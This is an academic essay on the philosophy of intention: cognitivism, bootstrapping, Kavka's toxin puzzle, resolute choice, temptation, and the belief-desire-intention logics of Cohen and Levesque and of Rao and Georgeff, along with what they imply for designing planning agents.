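Cognitivism is attractive mainly because it promises to explain why intentions should be consistent. If intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, then someone who intends both to see the musical and to attend a concert elsewhere, while knowing that she cannot do both, has inconsistent beliefs. Means-end coherence might have a similar source. If a man believes that he will visit his sister and that this requires buying a ticket today, but has no belief that he will buy one, there is an obvious gap in his beliefs about the future.

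Setiya defends the link with belief as a necessary truth about intentional action. On his view, people who do something intentionally believe that they are doing it, are at least more confident of it than they would otherwise be, or do it by doing other things that meet one of these conditions. The condition about confidence covers someone recovering from paralysis who tries to clench his fists before he knows whether he can.

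Sinhababu's counterexample concerns a fidgety girl called Bridget. A wizard has falsely convinced her that if she ever intends to bounce in her chair, she will stop moving and it will only seem to her that she is bouncing. She is 99 percent sure of this. A demon then appears who eats anyone who is not bouncing. Bridget, who was already bouncing without meaning to, starts to bounce on purpose to save her life, and concludes that she is almost certainly sitting still. Her intention has made her less confident that she is doing what she intends. Setiya answers such cases by comparing the agent with someone whose automatic movements have been switched off, but the only apparent reason to choose that comparison is that it saves the principle.

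Bratman objects in *Intention, Belief, and Instrumental Rationality* that people can have coherent beliefs without coherent intentions, because they can be wrong about what they intend. Suppose the man who means to visit his sister believes that he intends to buy a ticket today, and therefore believes that he will buy one, but he never actually decided to. His beliefs are coherent, yet he intends an end without intending the means that he believes it requires now. This is the fault that cognitivists wanted to explain.

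A cognitivist who identifies intentions with a special kind of belief can say that the agent has only an ordinary belief about the ticket. But an ordinary belief fills the gap in his picture of the future just as well. He still lacks whatever would get him to buy the ticket, and demands on belief do not explain why he should have it.

### Castelfranchi's stages

Castelfranchi thinks that the mistake lies in starting from desires. He uses "goal" more broadly, for an internal representation of a state of the world that can come to govern behaviour. Desires are one kind of goal, and duties are another. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) argues that an intention may therefore begin with a norm or an order that the agent has taken on, without first being a desire. An intention is what a goal becomes after a series of tests, most of which depend on the agent's beliefs. Paglieri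 and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, distinguish four stages:

| Stage | Process | Beliefs that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Active goal | Activation | Some belief triggers the goal or meets a condition built into it |
| Pursuable goal | Evaluation | The agent does not believe that the goal is impossible, already achieved, or about to come about by itself |
| Chosen goal | Deliberation | The agent does not believe that the cost is prohibitive. She either sees no conflict with other goals or prefers no conflicting goal to this one |
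| Executive goal | Checking | The agent does not believe that she lacks the skill or that the necessary conditions are missing |

Most of the tests are negative. A goal becomes pursuable if the agent has no belief that rules it out, so an agent can pursue something without ever having asked whether it is possible. Evaluation removes goals that leave the agent nothing to do. Someone may hope for a sunny day tomorrow but cannot intend one, because she can't control the weather.

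An intention also has two parts, an outcome and an action. In Paglieri and Castelfranchi's notation, an agent has a future-directed intention that *p* if and only if *p* and doing some action *A* are both chosen goals and the agent believes that *A* is a means to *p*. The intention becomes present-directed when *A* reaches the executive stage, so the last stage differs from the previous one only in readiness. Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, gives the example of deciding in February to go to Capri at Easter. The intention is already "in agenda", where it takes up resources and limits his other decisions, though he is not yet acting on it.

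This model explains in more detail than Bratman's theory where intentions come from and why people abandon them. For instance, someone who stops believing she can afford the trip may drop the goal or put it on hold, because that belief helped support it. The model thus gives a designer a list of things to monitor.

The formal definition of a chosen goal is less successful. In the library example, Bratman knows of nothing that prevents him from going, can afford to go, and prefers the library to the concert. Being in the library and taking the bus there are therefore both chosen goals, so the definition implies that he intends to go while he is still making up his mind. The result is worse in the bookstore example. He prefers neither store to the other, so visiting each one is a chosen goal, although he knows he can visit only one.

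Castelfranchi's 2014 list avoids these results by adding requirements. The agent must have "decided" to pursue the goal, the goal must be consistent with her other intentions, and choosing it must commit her to giving it priority over new competing goals. He cites Bratman for the commitment. The earlier presentation lists "commitment & intentional inertia" as a problem for future work. The belief tests therefore explain which goals an agent can adopt, but what separates an adopted goal from a merely attractive one still needs its own explanation.

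This is not a problem for Castelfranchi's view. He and Paglieri call their reduction "non-eliminativist", meaning that intentions are real and distinctive mental states, even though they are made up of simpler ones.

### What a designer can ignore

Reductionists have no reason to dispute Cariani's view that a designer of artificial agents need not settle whether intentions reduce to other states. Sinhababu presents his account as a theory of human psychology, and says engineers could follow Bratman and build artificial intelligences whose intentions are not made up of beliefs and desires.

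Still, a designer who took Ridge's conditions as a specification could have the program check them when it makes a decision and store the result, so that other processes can look up "library, noon" as an adopted goal. Or the program could store only beliefs and desires, and recalculate whether the conditions hold each time a process needs to know. Both programs would fit the reduction. But the one that recalculates would have to compare the library with every incompatible option to see whether the desire was still predominant, which is much of the work that adopting a goal was supposed to avoid. It could also stop intending to go to the library whenever the appeal of the concert rose slightly. Cariani insists that a mechanism for reopening decisions must use fewer resources than deliberation, and a program that repeats the whole comparison each time can't meet that requirement.

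His claim therefore holds for what intentions are made of. The reduction does not settle whether adopting a goal leaves a record, which a designer must still decide. The record need not sit in a separate store. Castelfranchi's model would suit a single list of goals, each with a field for its current stage. If the planner and the filter can read that field and act on it, the program explicitly represents which goals it has adopted, just as it would with a separate store of intentions.

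If a reduction succeeds, intention is not a basic mental state, but the undecided man still differs from the man who has decided on the library. Ridge's fourth condition and Sinhababu's third are both attempts to capture that difference. An investigator who found no separate store of intentions in a brain or a trained network might still find that a decision changes how the same desires and beliefs are connected.

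It is less clear whether Ridge's account can explain the demands of rationality on intention. When a critic finds a feature of intention that the account has missed, Ridge generally adds another desire or belief. That may work for features such as resistance to reconsideration. But a person can have any number of conflicting desires without making a mistake, and it is not obvious why adding more should produce a state in which conflict is irrational.

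## Whether having adopted a goal is a reason to keep it

Suppose a man decides to walk home across a frozen lake, although the ice is thin and the road is just as short. If Bratman is right about intentions, the decision will shape his reasoning. He will look for a good place to step onto the ice and turn down a friend's offer of a lift. It does not follow that he has a reason to cross the lake. He had none before he decided, and it would be odd if he could create one just by deciding.

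Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. In *Are Intentions Reasons?*, Broome (2001) credits the objection to Bratman and applies it to an act that a person has no reason either to do or to avoid. If intentions are reasons and she decides to do it, she has one reason in favour and none against, so she ought to do it. It seems implausible that merely deciding to do something could make it what she ought to do.

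Yet the planning theory's demand for means-end coherence seems to require that intending to do something gives a person some kind of reason to do it. If someone intends to go to Paris and believes she must buy a ticket today to get there, but her intention gives her no reason to go, it is hard to say what she does wrong by not deciding to buy the ticket.

### Requirements without reasons

Broome (2005) answers in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* that rationality requires only that her attitudes fit together, so that if she intends the end and believes the means necessary, she intends the means. She can comply by deciding to buy the ticket or by giving up Paris. The man at the lake can likewise comply by staying off the ice.

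Joseph Raz agrees that people cannot create reasons by adopting ends, but he draws a more sceptical conclusion in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005). As Broome reconstructs it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe some means to be necessary, you intend the means.
2. Suppose you always have a reason to do what rationality requires.
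3. Then you always have a reason to make this conditional true: to intend the means if you intend the end.
4. So whenever you intend an end, you have a reason to intend the means.
5. But a pointless or harmful end gives you no such reason, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

Broome rejects the move from step 3 to step 4 because a reason to do one of two things need not be a reason to do each of them. In his example, someone has a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. She could avoid it by eating the lunch in front of her or by killing herself. She has a reason to eat the lunch but no reason to kill herself. Similarly, the man at the lake may have a reason to either drop his plan or prepare for it, without having a reason to prepare.

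This reply blocks Raz's argument without showing that rationality does give us reasons. Broome says that he once carelessly wrote as if it did, and that he has since become agnostic. Raz (2005), replying to critics in *Instrumental Rationality*, assumes that reasons for and against actions consist of facts about their value, and deciding to cross the lake doesn't make crossing it more valuable. But his position leaves coherence some value, because he thinks people have good reason to be rational agents, given what they can achieve by being so. Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, describes the relevant dispositions, on Raz's view, as virtues of agency. A disposition can be well worth having even if there isn't a reason to act on it every time.

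Niko Kolodny has wider doubts, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats Raz's objections as special cases of them. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Kolodny argues that coherence seems to have authority because of how things look to the person. Someone who believes she has conclusive reason to buy a ticket will feel that she ought to buy it. A critic who calls her irrational for not buying it is pointing out what follows from her belief, and that belief may be false.

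Sceptics can also explain much of what is wrong with conflicting intentions by appealing to ordinary reasons. Bratman's traveller would waste a fare or let his friend down if he arranged both the limousine and the meeting, which is a reason not to arrange both, whether or not there is a norm of consistency. The hard case for sceptics is someone who has made no arrangements yet and will drop one of the intentions before making any. Defenders of the norm think this person is already making a mistake, while sceptics think the only thing to criticise is the risk of later trouble.

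### What Bratman offers instead

Bratman agrees that intentions do not provide reasons in the way desires and beliefs do. In his 1992 paper on stability, he calls them "framework reasons". They affect which options a person should consider, but their force ultimately comes from how much the whole practice of planning helps her to satisfy her rational desires. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) lists three arguments Bratman gives for stability. Acting on an intention changes the world in ways that often make it more sensible to continue, which Bratman calls a "snowball effect". Reconsidering takes time and may unsettle other plans. And because people's mental resources are limited, they have to rely on habits about when to reconsider, which work better if they lean towards leaving plans alone.

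All three concern what planning is good for, so they again face Raz's question of why the general usefulness of planning should give someone a reason to be coherent on an occasion when it is not useful. Bratman later tries to answer this by appealing to self-governance. People govern their own lives only if they have a position on practical questions, and their plans help to determine that position. Someone who intends two things she knows are incompatible has no clear position on either. If she has a reason to govern herself, she therefore has a reason to be coherent now, and not only in the long run. This argument does not bootstrap a reason to cross the lake, because the man can restore coherence by giving up his plan. But it does assume that everyone has a reason to govern themselves, which a thoroughgoing sceptic can deny.

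The argument for stability depends more on usefulness. Nobody can deliberate about whether to reconsider an intention every time something changes, so Bratman thinks that habit usually determines whether people reconsider. On his two-tier account, it is reasonable for a person not to reconsider an intention when this results from a habit with good enough long-term effects.

Suppose a theatregoer meets 100 surprises in a year, such as a more expensive ticket or a rival concert. Changing her plan would gain her 10 units of value in ten of these cases and nothing in the others, and reconsidering takes away 2 units each time. If she always reconsiders, she gains 100 units and loses 200. If she never does, she breaks even. If she has a habit of reconsidering in only 15 cases, including eight of the ten where changing her plan would help, she gains 80 and loses 30, so she ends up 50 ahead. Reconsidering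 in the other two would also have left her better off. On Bratman's account, she can still be reasonable in keeping to her plan in those two cases, because she is following a good habit and nobody can form a perfect one.

He also counts benefits of coordination that have little to do with the effort of thinking. People are more willing to arrange lunch with a friend who rarely reopens such arrangements. An author can more easily justify the early sacrifices a book requires if she can trust herself not to abandon it at the first excuse.

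But suppose one of the two opportunities she would have missed becomes obvious to her. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised a similar difficulty for rule utilitarians, who judge rules by their consequences and actions by the rules. If breaking a promise to a dying person on a desert island would plainly do the most good, someone who values the rule only for its consequences seems to have no reason to follow it. Smart called following it anyway "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman avoids the analogous charge by letting habit govern only the cases that are not obvious. If it is obvious to someone that she would do better to reconsider, even after counting the drawbacks of reconsidering, she must reconsider, unless she has some special reason to distrust her own judgement.

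Edward McClennen defends a stronger kind of commitment, which he calls resolute choice. A resolute chooser carries out the plan she adopted, in accordance with a beneficial policy, even if her ordinary reasons at the time of action all favor doing something else. Bratman interprets this as an unrestricted two-tier view, which is his own view without the exception for obvious cases.

### The toxin puzzle

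*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case that separates the two views. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her account by morning. She does not have to drink the toxin to get the money. Suppose the money is worth 100 units to her and a day of illness is worth −5.

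1. Even if she had to drink, the deal would leave her 95 ahead, so she has every reason to form the intention.
2. By the afternoon, she will already know whether she has the money. Drinking will not affect that, so she will be comparing a loss of 5 with no loss, and she will not drink.
3. She can foresee all of this at midnight. Someone who expects to change her mind does not intend to drink.
4. The scanner therefore finds no intention, and she gets nothing.

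Kavka does not let the agent use tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or signing a contract that would give all her money to her least favourite political party if she failed to drink the toxin. He concludes that people cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit them, and that the same is true of beliefs. Intentions depend on reasons for the intended action, and she has no reason to drink.

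This explanation may be too simple. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports the objection that people can form intentions, sometimes rationally, for the benefits of having them. Someone might settle her holiday plans tonight partly so that she can stop worrying about them and sleep. But she also has reasons to go on the holiday, while the person in the toxin case has no reason to drink the toxin.

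McClennen alters the puzzle so that the machine also tests whether she will later reconsider and abandon her plan. Now only someone who would drink can win. McClennen thinks she should be that kind of person, and should then drink. He argues that Bratman's own framework supports this. Bratman accepts that stable plans are valuable partly because they coordinate a person's present and future selves, and her selves at midnight and the next afternoon have a coordination problem. If they solve it, she ends up with 95 units instead of nothing.

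Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* quotes a similar test from David Gauthier. An agent can rationally make a commitment, and later consider only actions compatible with it, even if another action would then be better. But in doing so, she must expect her life to go better than if she had made no commitment. The woman passes this test in the afternoon, because she compares drinking after winning the money with never having had the money. The man at the lake fails it, since he would have been better off without his decision. Gauthier can thus defend keeping some commitments when another action would be better, without implying that having made a foolish decision is a reason to carry it out.

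Bratman replies that if she deliberates in the afternoon, only the prospects still open to her should count, and these are a painless afternoon and a painful one. The painless one is obviously better, so his restricted view does not tell her to drink. A defender of resolute choice could answer that she is not worshipping a rule. Nothing has changed since midnight, and she may simply be refusing to reconsider a question she has already considered adequately. This is a good reason not to reopen the question, but it is a weaker defense of drinking once she is looking at the vial and can see without effort that drinking will only make her ill.

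The resolute chooser ends up richer, which is a serious point in McClennen's favour. It shows most directly that being a resolute person would be profitable. Whether drinking is rational is a further question because, as with Raz, a good reason to have a disposition may not be a reason to act on it every time.

### One more beer

Temptation can make sticking to a plan seem much more reasonable. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, quotes Bratman's example of Ann, who enjoys a beer with dinner and a good book afterwards. If she has a second beer, she cannot concentrate on the book. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and the book. After the first beer, she briefly prefers a second, though not compulsively. Her preferences might look like this:

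| Time | One beer, then the book | Two beers, no book |
|---|---|---|
| Before dinner | 10 | 6 |
| After the first beer | 10 | 12 |
| At bedtime | 10 | 6 |

If Ann acts on her ranking at the time, she drinks the second beer. Bratman's 1992 account does not help much, because it deals with changes in a person's beliefs while her basic desires stay the same. His *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* discusses changing preferences. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman rejects "sophistication", which cannot explain why someone should ever stick to a plan against her current ranking, and "resolution", which leaves her too little room to change the plan. He instead proposes a condition about regret. Ann should follow her plan because she can expect to be glad at bedtime if she keeps to one beer and sorry if she does not. The woman with the toxin should not drink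 it, since she can expect to regret doing so.

This gives plausible answers in both cases, but it needs an explanation of why Ann's view at bedtime should count against her view at the table. According to Bruxvoort, Bratman's explanation is that recognising oneself as an agent who persists through time involves some concern for one's own future. If Ann's preference for the second beer were going to last, the case for declining it would be much weaker.

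On Holton's account, Ann could hold out by forming a resolution, which combines an intention to stop at one beer with an intention not to let that intention be deflected. The second intention entrenches the original decision but does not add a reason, which would be bootstrapping. Alida Liberman objects that temptation will undermine both intentions. If the second beer seems worth having, Ann seems to have a reason to intend to have it, and therefore to reconsider her plan. That gives her an apparent reason to reconsider her intention not to reconsider. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, much like the fourth condition in Ridge's account of intention. She thinks this desire can survive because it draws on a separate wish to be an effective agent.

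Bruxvoort doubts that it will, since one desire seems no safer from temptation than another. She adds that effective people do not keep every resolution. A runner who follows her training plan obsessively, for example, is likely to injure herself. She concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that is not tempted. That may be the best long-term policy, but it will not help Ann tonight. Liberman's objection is strongest if Ann is already weighing the second beer. If her resolution keeps her from considering whether to drink it, she may never think about the apparent reasons to reconsider. Whether resolutions work this way is largely a question for psychology.

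In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman criticises both Holton and Bratman. He asks how a past decision can make it rational for someone to follow through when she would abandon it if she reconsidered. He answers that someone who forms an intention expects her later self to be "swept along" by a story she is already taking part in.

### Options that cannot be ranked

Stability may matter even when nothing tempts the agent and her preferences never change. Suppose a student has to choose between medicine and music, and finds the two careers incommensurable. She prefers neither, and a £5,000 scholarship for medicine would not change that, although it would if the careers were equally good for her. She still prefers medicine with the scholarship to medicine without it.

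1. In April, she accepts a place to study medicine, with the scholarship.
2. In May, she gives it up for a place to study music. Medicine with £5,000 is not better than music, so she has no reason to refuse.
3. In June, she gives up music and returns to medicine, but the scholarship has gone to someone else. Music is not better than medicine without the money, so again she has no reason to refuse.

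She now has the same place that she had in April and is £5,000 worse off. Each exchange was acceptable if she compared only the two options it involved. She would still have the scholarship if she had treated her choice in April as settled unless something relevant changed. Even if she had moved to music and then treated that choice as settled, she would at least not have ended up with something plainly worse than what she had given up.

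Broome holds that a person must act on an intention until she deliberately repudiates it, but that she needs no reason to repudiate it. The student would therefore be at fault if she enrolled in music while still intending to study medicine. But if she repudiates her old intention at each step, she violates no requirement and still loses £5,000. This seems to be a weakness in Broome's view if norms on intention are supposed to protect people from such losses.

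Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, would look for the fault in her actions. He holds that the demands of practical rationality apply to what people do and to their judgements about what they should do, and that intentions for the future create no further demands. In his example, someone chooses Paris from several equally good holiday destinations and buys a nonrefundable ticket a few days later. After the purchase, her actions and her judgements about them can explain anything rationality requires of her. Special norms on intention could make a difference only in the days between the decision and the purchase.

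Tenenbaum considers four such norms, under which a person should not reconsider an intention too readily, drop it without reconsidering, or change her mind gratuitously after reconsidering, and should intend the means to what she intends. He argues that only the first is justified, because it rests on the limits of human time and information and not on the nature of intention. He challenges the norms on persistence by comparing intention with belief. It may seem that a juror who believes the defendant is guilty should not suspend judgement without new evidence. If the evidence permits only belief or only suspending judgement, a separate norm against switching is superfluous. If it permits both, Tenenbaum thinks the norm is false. He imagines people who reasonably differ in how much evidence they need to believe something, and someone who grows more cautious over time.

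Tenenbaum's view fits the student's case fairly well. She would have lost nothing by changing her mind repeatedly before accepting any place. She lost the scholarship through a series of actions that together defeated her own preferences, and Tenenbaum treats a long project as a single extended action, subject to the ordinary requirement to take effective means. But she cannot avoid the loss by comparing only the options in front of her. She must either stick to her earlier choice or remember what she has given up and refuse anything worse.

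### One standard or two

Bratman's conjecture about artificial planners, in the 1992 paper, depends on a difference between reflective agents and the designers of programs. Smart's problem arises for what Bratman calls reflective agents, who seek to justify both their rules and their particular actions. A program's designer only has to choose the rules. He can build in whichever strategy of reconsideration works well enough overall, without also having to justify following it in an awkward case. He might include an exception for obvious cases, but only if the program does better with one. For some range of problems, he might find that resolute choice does better.

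DeHelian and McClennen replied in 1993 that people and machines do not need different standards. They deny that McClennen ever defended the unrestricted view. They argue that the approach he did defend reduces Smart's problem, as Bratman's restriction does, and that Bratman could adopt it without giving up his central analysis of plans. There are also other reasons to doubt the contrast between people and machines. Reconsideration takes time in any physical system, and people cannot override all of their habits of reasoning by reflecting on them.

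Bratman contrasts reflective planners with unreflective ones more than people with machines. A designer has complete freedom with a thermostat-like program that never examines its own strategy. If an artificial agent can assess its strategy and the case at hand, and looks for a justification of each, it meets Bratman's description of a reflective agent and will face the same difficulty as the woman with the toxin.

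If the sceptics are right, an agent that drops an adopted goal on a whim breaks no special rule of rationality, though it may waste effort or let others down. A designer would still have good reason to make reconsideration rare and to keep a record of which goals the agent has adopted. But the designer should be wary of protecting those goals by adding a bonus to their value whenever the agent compares them with alternatives. Cancellation fees and broken arrangements belong in the comparison because switching really would cause them. A bonus given only because a goal was adopted would build bootstrapping into the program. With a bonus of 6 units, an agent that had somehow adopted the goal of drinking the toxin would still drink it after reconsidering in the afternoon, because the bonus would outweigh the 5 units of illness.

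## Logics and agent programs with a place for adopted goals

A designer who wants an agent to keep its adopted goals has to specify when it may give them up. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque tried to do this in formal logic at the end of the 1980s. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque 1990) analyses intention in terms of belief and goal, without a basic operator for intention. A goal counts as an intention largely because of how the agent keeps it. The title of a companion paper, *Intention is choice with commitment*, describes the approach well.

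### Goals that persist

The logic represents an agent's state of mind by sets of possible worlds, where each world is a single line of events running from the past into the future. The agent believes whatever is true in every world compatible with her beliefs. She has chosen some or all of those worlds, and her goals are whatever is true in every chosen world. If a patient has the goal of getting a tooth filled, a dentist fills it at some point in every world the patient has chosen.

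A goal in this sense is already more than a desire. The traveller can want to see both the musical in New York and the concert in Washington, but no world she believes possible contains both on the same weekend, so she cannot have both as goals. The logic has no operator for options she finds attractive but hasn't chosen.

Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal. With GOAL for what the agent has chosen, it is:

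P-GOAL(x, φ) ≡ GOAL(x, LATER φ) ∧ BEL(x, ¬φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, φ) ∨ BEL(x, □¬φ), ¬GOAL(x, LATER φ))

LATER φ means that φ is false now but will be true at some time, and □¬φ means that φ is false from now on. An agent x therefore has φ as a persistent goal if:

1. she has chosen that φ will come about later;
2. she believes that φ is not yet true;
3. she will not give up this choice before she believes either that φ is true or that it never will be.

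Intending to do an action *a* is then a persistent goal of a particular kind:

INTEND₁(x, a) ≡ P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark indicates a test that must succeed at that point, and the semicolon means "followed by". In words, the agent has a persistent goal of having done *a* immediately after believing that she was about to do it. Requiring this belief rules out accidents, so a patient who intends to take a pill but unknowingly swallows it in her food has not done what she intended.

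An agent who intends to bring about a state of affairs must be committed to having done something that produces it. She must have believed beforehand that some course of events would produce it, and the course that actually does so must be compatible with what she chose. This last condition addresses an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which a man intends to kill his uncle, drives off agitated, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He causes the death he wanted, but not in a way he had chosen.

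The third condition on persistent goals is about the future. Suppose two patients have the same beliefs and goals today, but one goes to the dentist next week and the other drops the idea tomorrow on a whim. The second patient does not have a persistent goal even today, because she will abandon it without believing it achieved or impossible. Nobody could discover this by examining her present state. The definition is therefore a poor guide to what a program should store, although it can serve as a standard for how the program should behave. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, the master's thesis that preceded the paper, notes that Cohen and Levesque offered their theory as a specification for designers and did not expect agents to reason in it.

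### Giving up too little or too much

Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, objects that the standard is too strict. In his example, Joe intends to go to Mars but then realises that he does not want to suffer through the training. He has not been to Mars and does not think it impossible to get there, so the definition requires him to keep his goal. Cohen and Levesque also let agents drop an intention when the reason for it lapses. Singh replies that this does not help Joe, who wanted to go so that he would appear in the history books as a pioneer, and still wants that.

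They could let Joe drop the goal once it becomes too burdensome to pursue. Singh thinks the theory would then reduce to the tautology that a rational agent should intend something for as long as doing so is useful. An agent also gains nothing from having intentions if it has to check at every moment whether they are useful. One could instead make Joe's goal conditional on the training being bearable, but then he would need to foresee everything that might reasonably change his mind. A condition broad enough to cover all of it, such as "as long as it is worth it", leads back to the tautology.

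Singh's own proposal treats commitment as a budget. An agent either has an intention or does not, but each intention has a number for how much effort he is prepared to spend on it. He sets this number when he adopts the intention, according to how much he expects to gain, and normally reconsiders only after exceeding it by some margin or running out of options that take little effort. Suppose someone allots 50 units of effort to reaching the airport by six. He spends 5 trying to hail a taxi and 10 walking to a busier street. He is still well within budget, so he asks a friend for a lift without reconsidering whether the trip is worthwhile. He will not hijack a bus, which is Singh's example of what excessive commitment might lead to. The budget lets an agent persist without constant recalculation, but an agent who follows it strictly could keep trying for some time after the trip has become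 pointless.

Singh later made three more technical criticisms, which Creel and colleagues try to answer. The most important concerns a theorem that certain persistent goals must come true:

1. Assume that no agent keeps an unachieved goal forever.
2. An agent can drop a persistent goal only after believing it achieved or impossible.
3. Suppose she never comes to believe it impossible. Then she must at some time believe it achieved.
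4. Suppose also that she is never wrong about whether it is achieved. Then it is achieved.

This argument doesn't require the agent to do anything. If her goal is that a stranger leaves her a fortune, and she meets the conditions, it follows that she will get the fortune by waiting. The fault lies in the combination of assumptions, since an agent who never acts may hold an unachieved goal indefinitely. Creel and colleagues change the assumptions so that an agent with a live commitment must eventually form an intention to act on it that she believes will succeed.

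The other two criticisms concern actions. A persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true, so a lumberjack who has just chopped at a tree cannot intend to have just chopped at it. Creel and colleagues reply that he intends each stroke to have a different result, because each cut must be deeper than the last. The original definition also requires an agent to know in advance every step by which she will carry out an intention, including how those steps will alternate with her other plans' steps. Their revision separates a weak intention, which needs no complete plan, from a strong intention to act now. The weak version is closer to Bratman's partial plans. The strong version requires the agent to believe she will succeed, so it excludes Bratman's player, who doubts he can hit the target but might still intend to.

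### Intention as a basic attitude

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, give intention its own operator, alongside those for belief and goal. Each possible world is a tree with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. "Optional" means true on at least one branch, and "inevitable" means true on all of them.

Suppose the patient believes that she can have the tooth filled on Monday, have it filled on Friday, or leave it alone. Her belief tree then has three branches. Her goal tree keeps the two on which a dentist fills the tooth, and her intention tree keeps only Monday, the appointment she has settled on. She would be content with Friday but has not adopted it. Rao and Georgeff's logic comes closer than Cohen and Levesque's to separating adopted goals from attractive options. It still leaves out much of what attracts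 her, such as her wish never to see a dentist again, because it requires goals to be consistent with each other and the agent to believe she can achieve them.

Having an intention and keeping it are also separate in this logic. A patient who drops her intention tomorrow on a whim can still have had it today. How long she keeps it depends on her commitment strategy, and Rao and Georgeff define three. With INTEND for an intention that φ will inevitably come about, ◇ for "eventually" and U for "until", each strategy has the form INTEND → inevitable (INTEND U condition):

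| Strategy | Condition | When the patient may drop her intention |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | Only when she believes the tooth has been filled |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | Also when she no longer believes she can get it filled |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | When she believes it has been filled, or getting it filled is no longer among her goals |

If Joe were open-minded, he could stop intending to go to Mars once going there was no longer one of his goals. If he were single-minded, he would have to keep that intention until he believed he could not get there. An agent can also combine the two strategies, and Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in one who is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. She can change her ends, but while she has an end, she does not reconsider her chosen means. Singh concludes from his own model that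 rational agents should not be more committed to their means than to their ends. The two positions are compatible only if giving up an end also releases the agent from the means to it.

None of the strategies lets the patient drop her intention just because something more attractive comes up, unless its appeal changes her goals. Open-mindedness therefore shifts Joe's problem from intentions to goals but doesn't solve it, because the logic does not determine when goals should change. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that they deal only with maintaining intentions, and leave deliberation and reconsideration for other work.

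Rao and Georgeff's first theorems about success resemble the one that Singh criticised. A blindly committed agent who cannot hold an intention forever will come to believe she has achieved it, whether or not she acts on it. Rao and Georgeff notice this, so they prove a further theorem about a single-minded agent who performs only intended actions and does not forget that her goal is still achievable. This agent will come to believe that she has succeeded, and if her beliefs are true, she will have succeeded.

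Whether a logic defines intention or takes it as basic does not determine what a program should store, and the same is true of the philosophical reductions. Creel points out that Cohen and Levesque's use of few basic operators helps implementers, because each extra operator complicates the logic. Creel also mentions applications of their theory in industrial robotics and in software for teams of agents. Rao and Georgeff's operator for intention gives the programmer little extra guidance, because the possible worlds in their logic do not correspond to anything in a program's memory.

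### The patient who does not intend the pain

A patient believes that having a tooth filled always hurts. She intends to have the filling, but it seems wrong to conclude that she also intends the pain. If she did, she would have reason to refuse an anaesthetic, and if the filling turned out to be painless, she would have to look for another way to feel pain. This is the side-effect problem, which Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) also call the "package deal" problem.

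Cohen and Levesque require the worlds an agent chooses to be ones she believes possible. If an agent believes that fillings always hurt, and she chooses only worlds in which a dentist fills her tooth, then she is in pain in all the worlds she chooses, so pain is one of her goals. For the same reason, if she believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, she has the goal that it will.

Their solution relies on persistence. Suppose she hears next week about a new anaesthetic and stops believing that the filling will hurt. She will then stop choosing the pain, although she has neither felt it nor come to believe that she never will. The pain was therefore not a persistent goal, so she did not intend it. But as Rao and Georgeff object, this works only if she stops believing at some point that fillings hurt. If she remains convinced until the dentist has finished, she may count as intending the pain.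 It is strange for what she intends today to depend on what she learns about anaesthetics next week.

Rao and Georgeff solve the problem by relaxing the link between goals and beliefs. Every world the patient believes possible must have a corresponding goal world, but she can also have goal worlds that correspond to no world she believes possible. If the filling is painless in one of these, pain is not a goal, however firmly and permanently she believes it will occur. The same construction applies to intentions. She can still use her belief about the pain in planning, for instance by taking a strong painkiller with her.

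This handles what she believes will follow from the filling, but not what follows by logic alone. In Rao and Georgeff's system, agents intend all the logical consequences of what they intend. If the patient intends that her tooth be filled, she also intends that either her tooth be filled or her house burn down. Rao and Georgeff recognise this as a form of logical omniscience, a defect of most possible-worlds logics, and mention a different semantics that would partly remove it. Creel and colleagues also concede that their revision of Cohen and Levesque leaves some of the side-effect problem unsolved.

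### Intentions as entries in a database

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham later proposed a more modest role for logic. He imagines a planner that decides what to do and a database that records the planner's beliefs and intentions. The logic specifies how the database should stay consistent when the planner adds an intention or the agent learns something new, without having to explain what intention is.

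Suppose the database contains the intention "dentist, Monday at three". The action has a precondition, that the surgery is open, and an expected result, a filled tooth. The agent can keep the entry as long as its beliefs allow for the surgery being open, even if it doesn't believe that it will be. Its beliefs must also allow the preconditions of all its intended actions to hold together. If the agent learns that the surgery is closed on Mondays, it first revises its beliefs and then removes the appointment. If the planner adds a meeting across town at three, the database has to drop one of the entries.

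The results an agent expects from an intention depend on its carrying the intention out. The agent can plan a meal for Monday evening on the assumption that the tooth will be filled by then, but it believes this only because it intends to keep the appointment. If it treated the belief as independent information, it might conclude that the tooth will be filled anyway and cancel the appointment. Rao and Georgeff discuss a similar mistake, the "Little Nell" problem, in which an agent drops an intention because it believes that carrying it out will achieve its goal.

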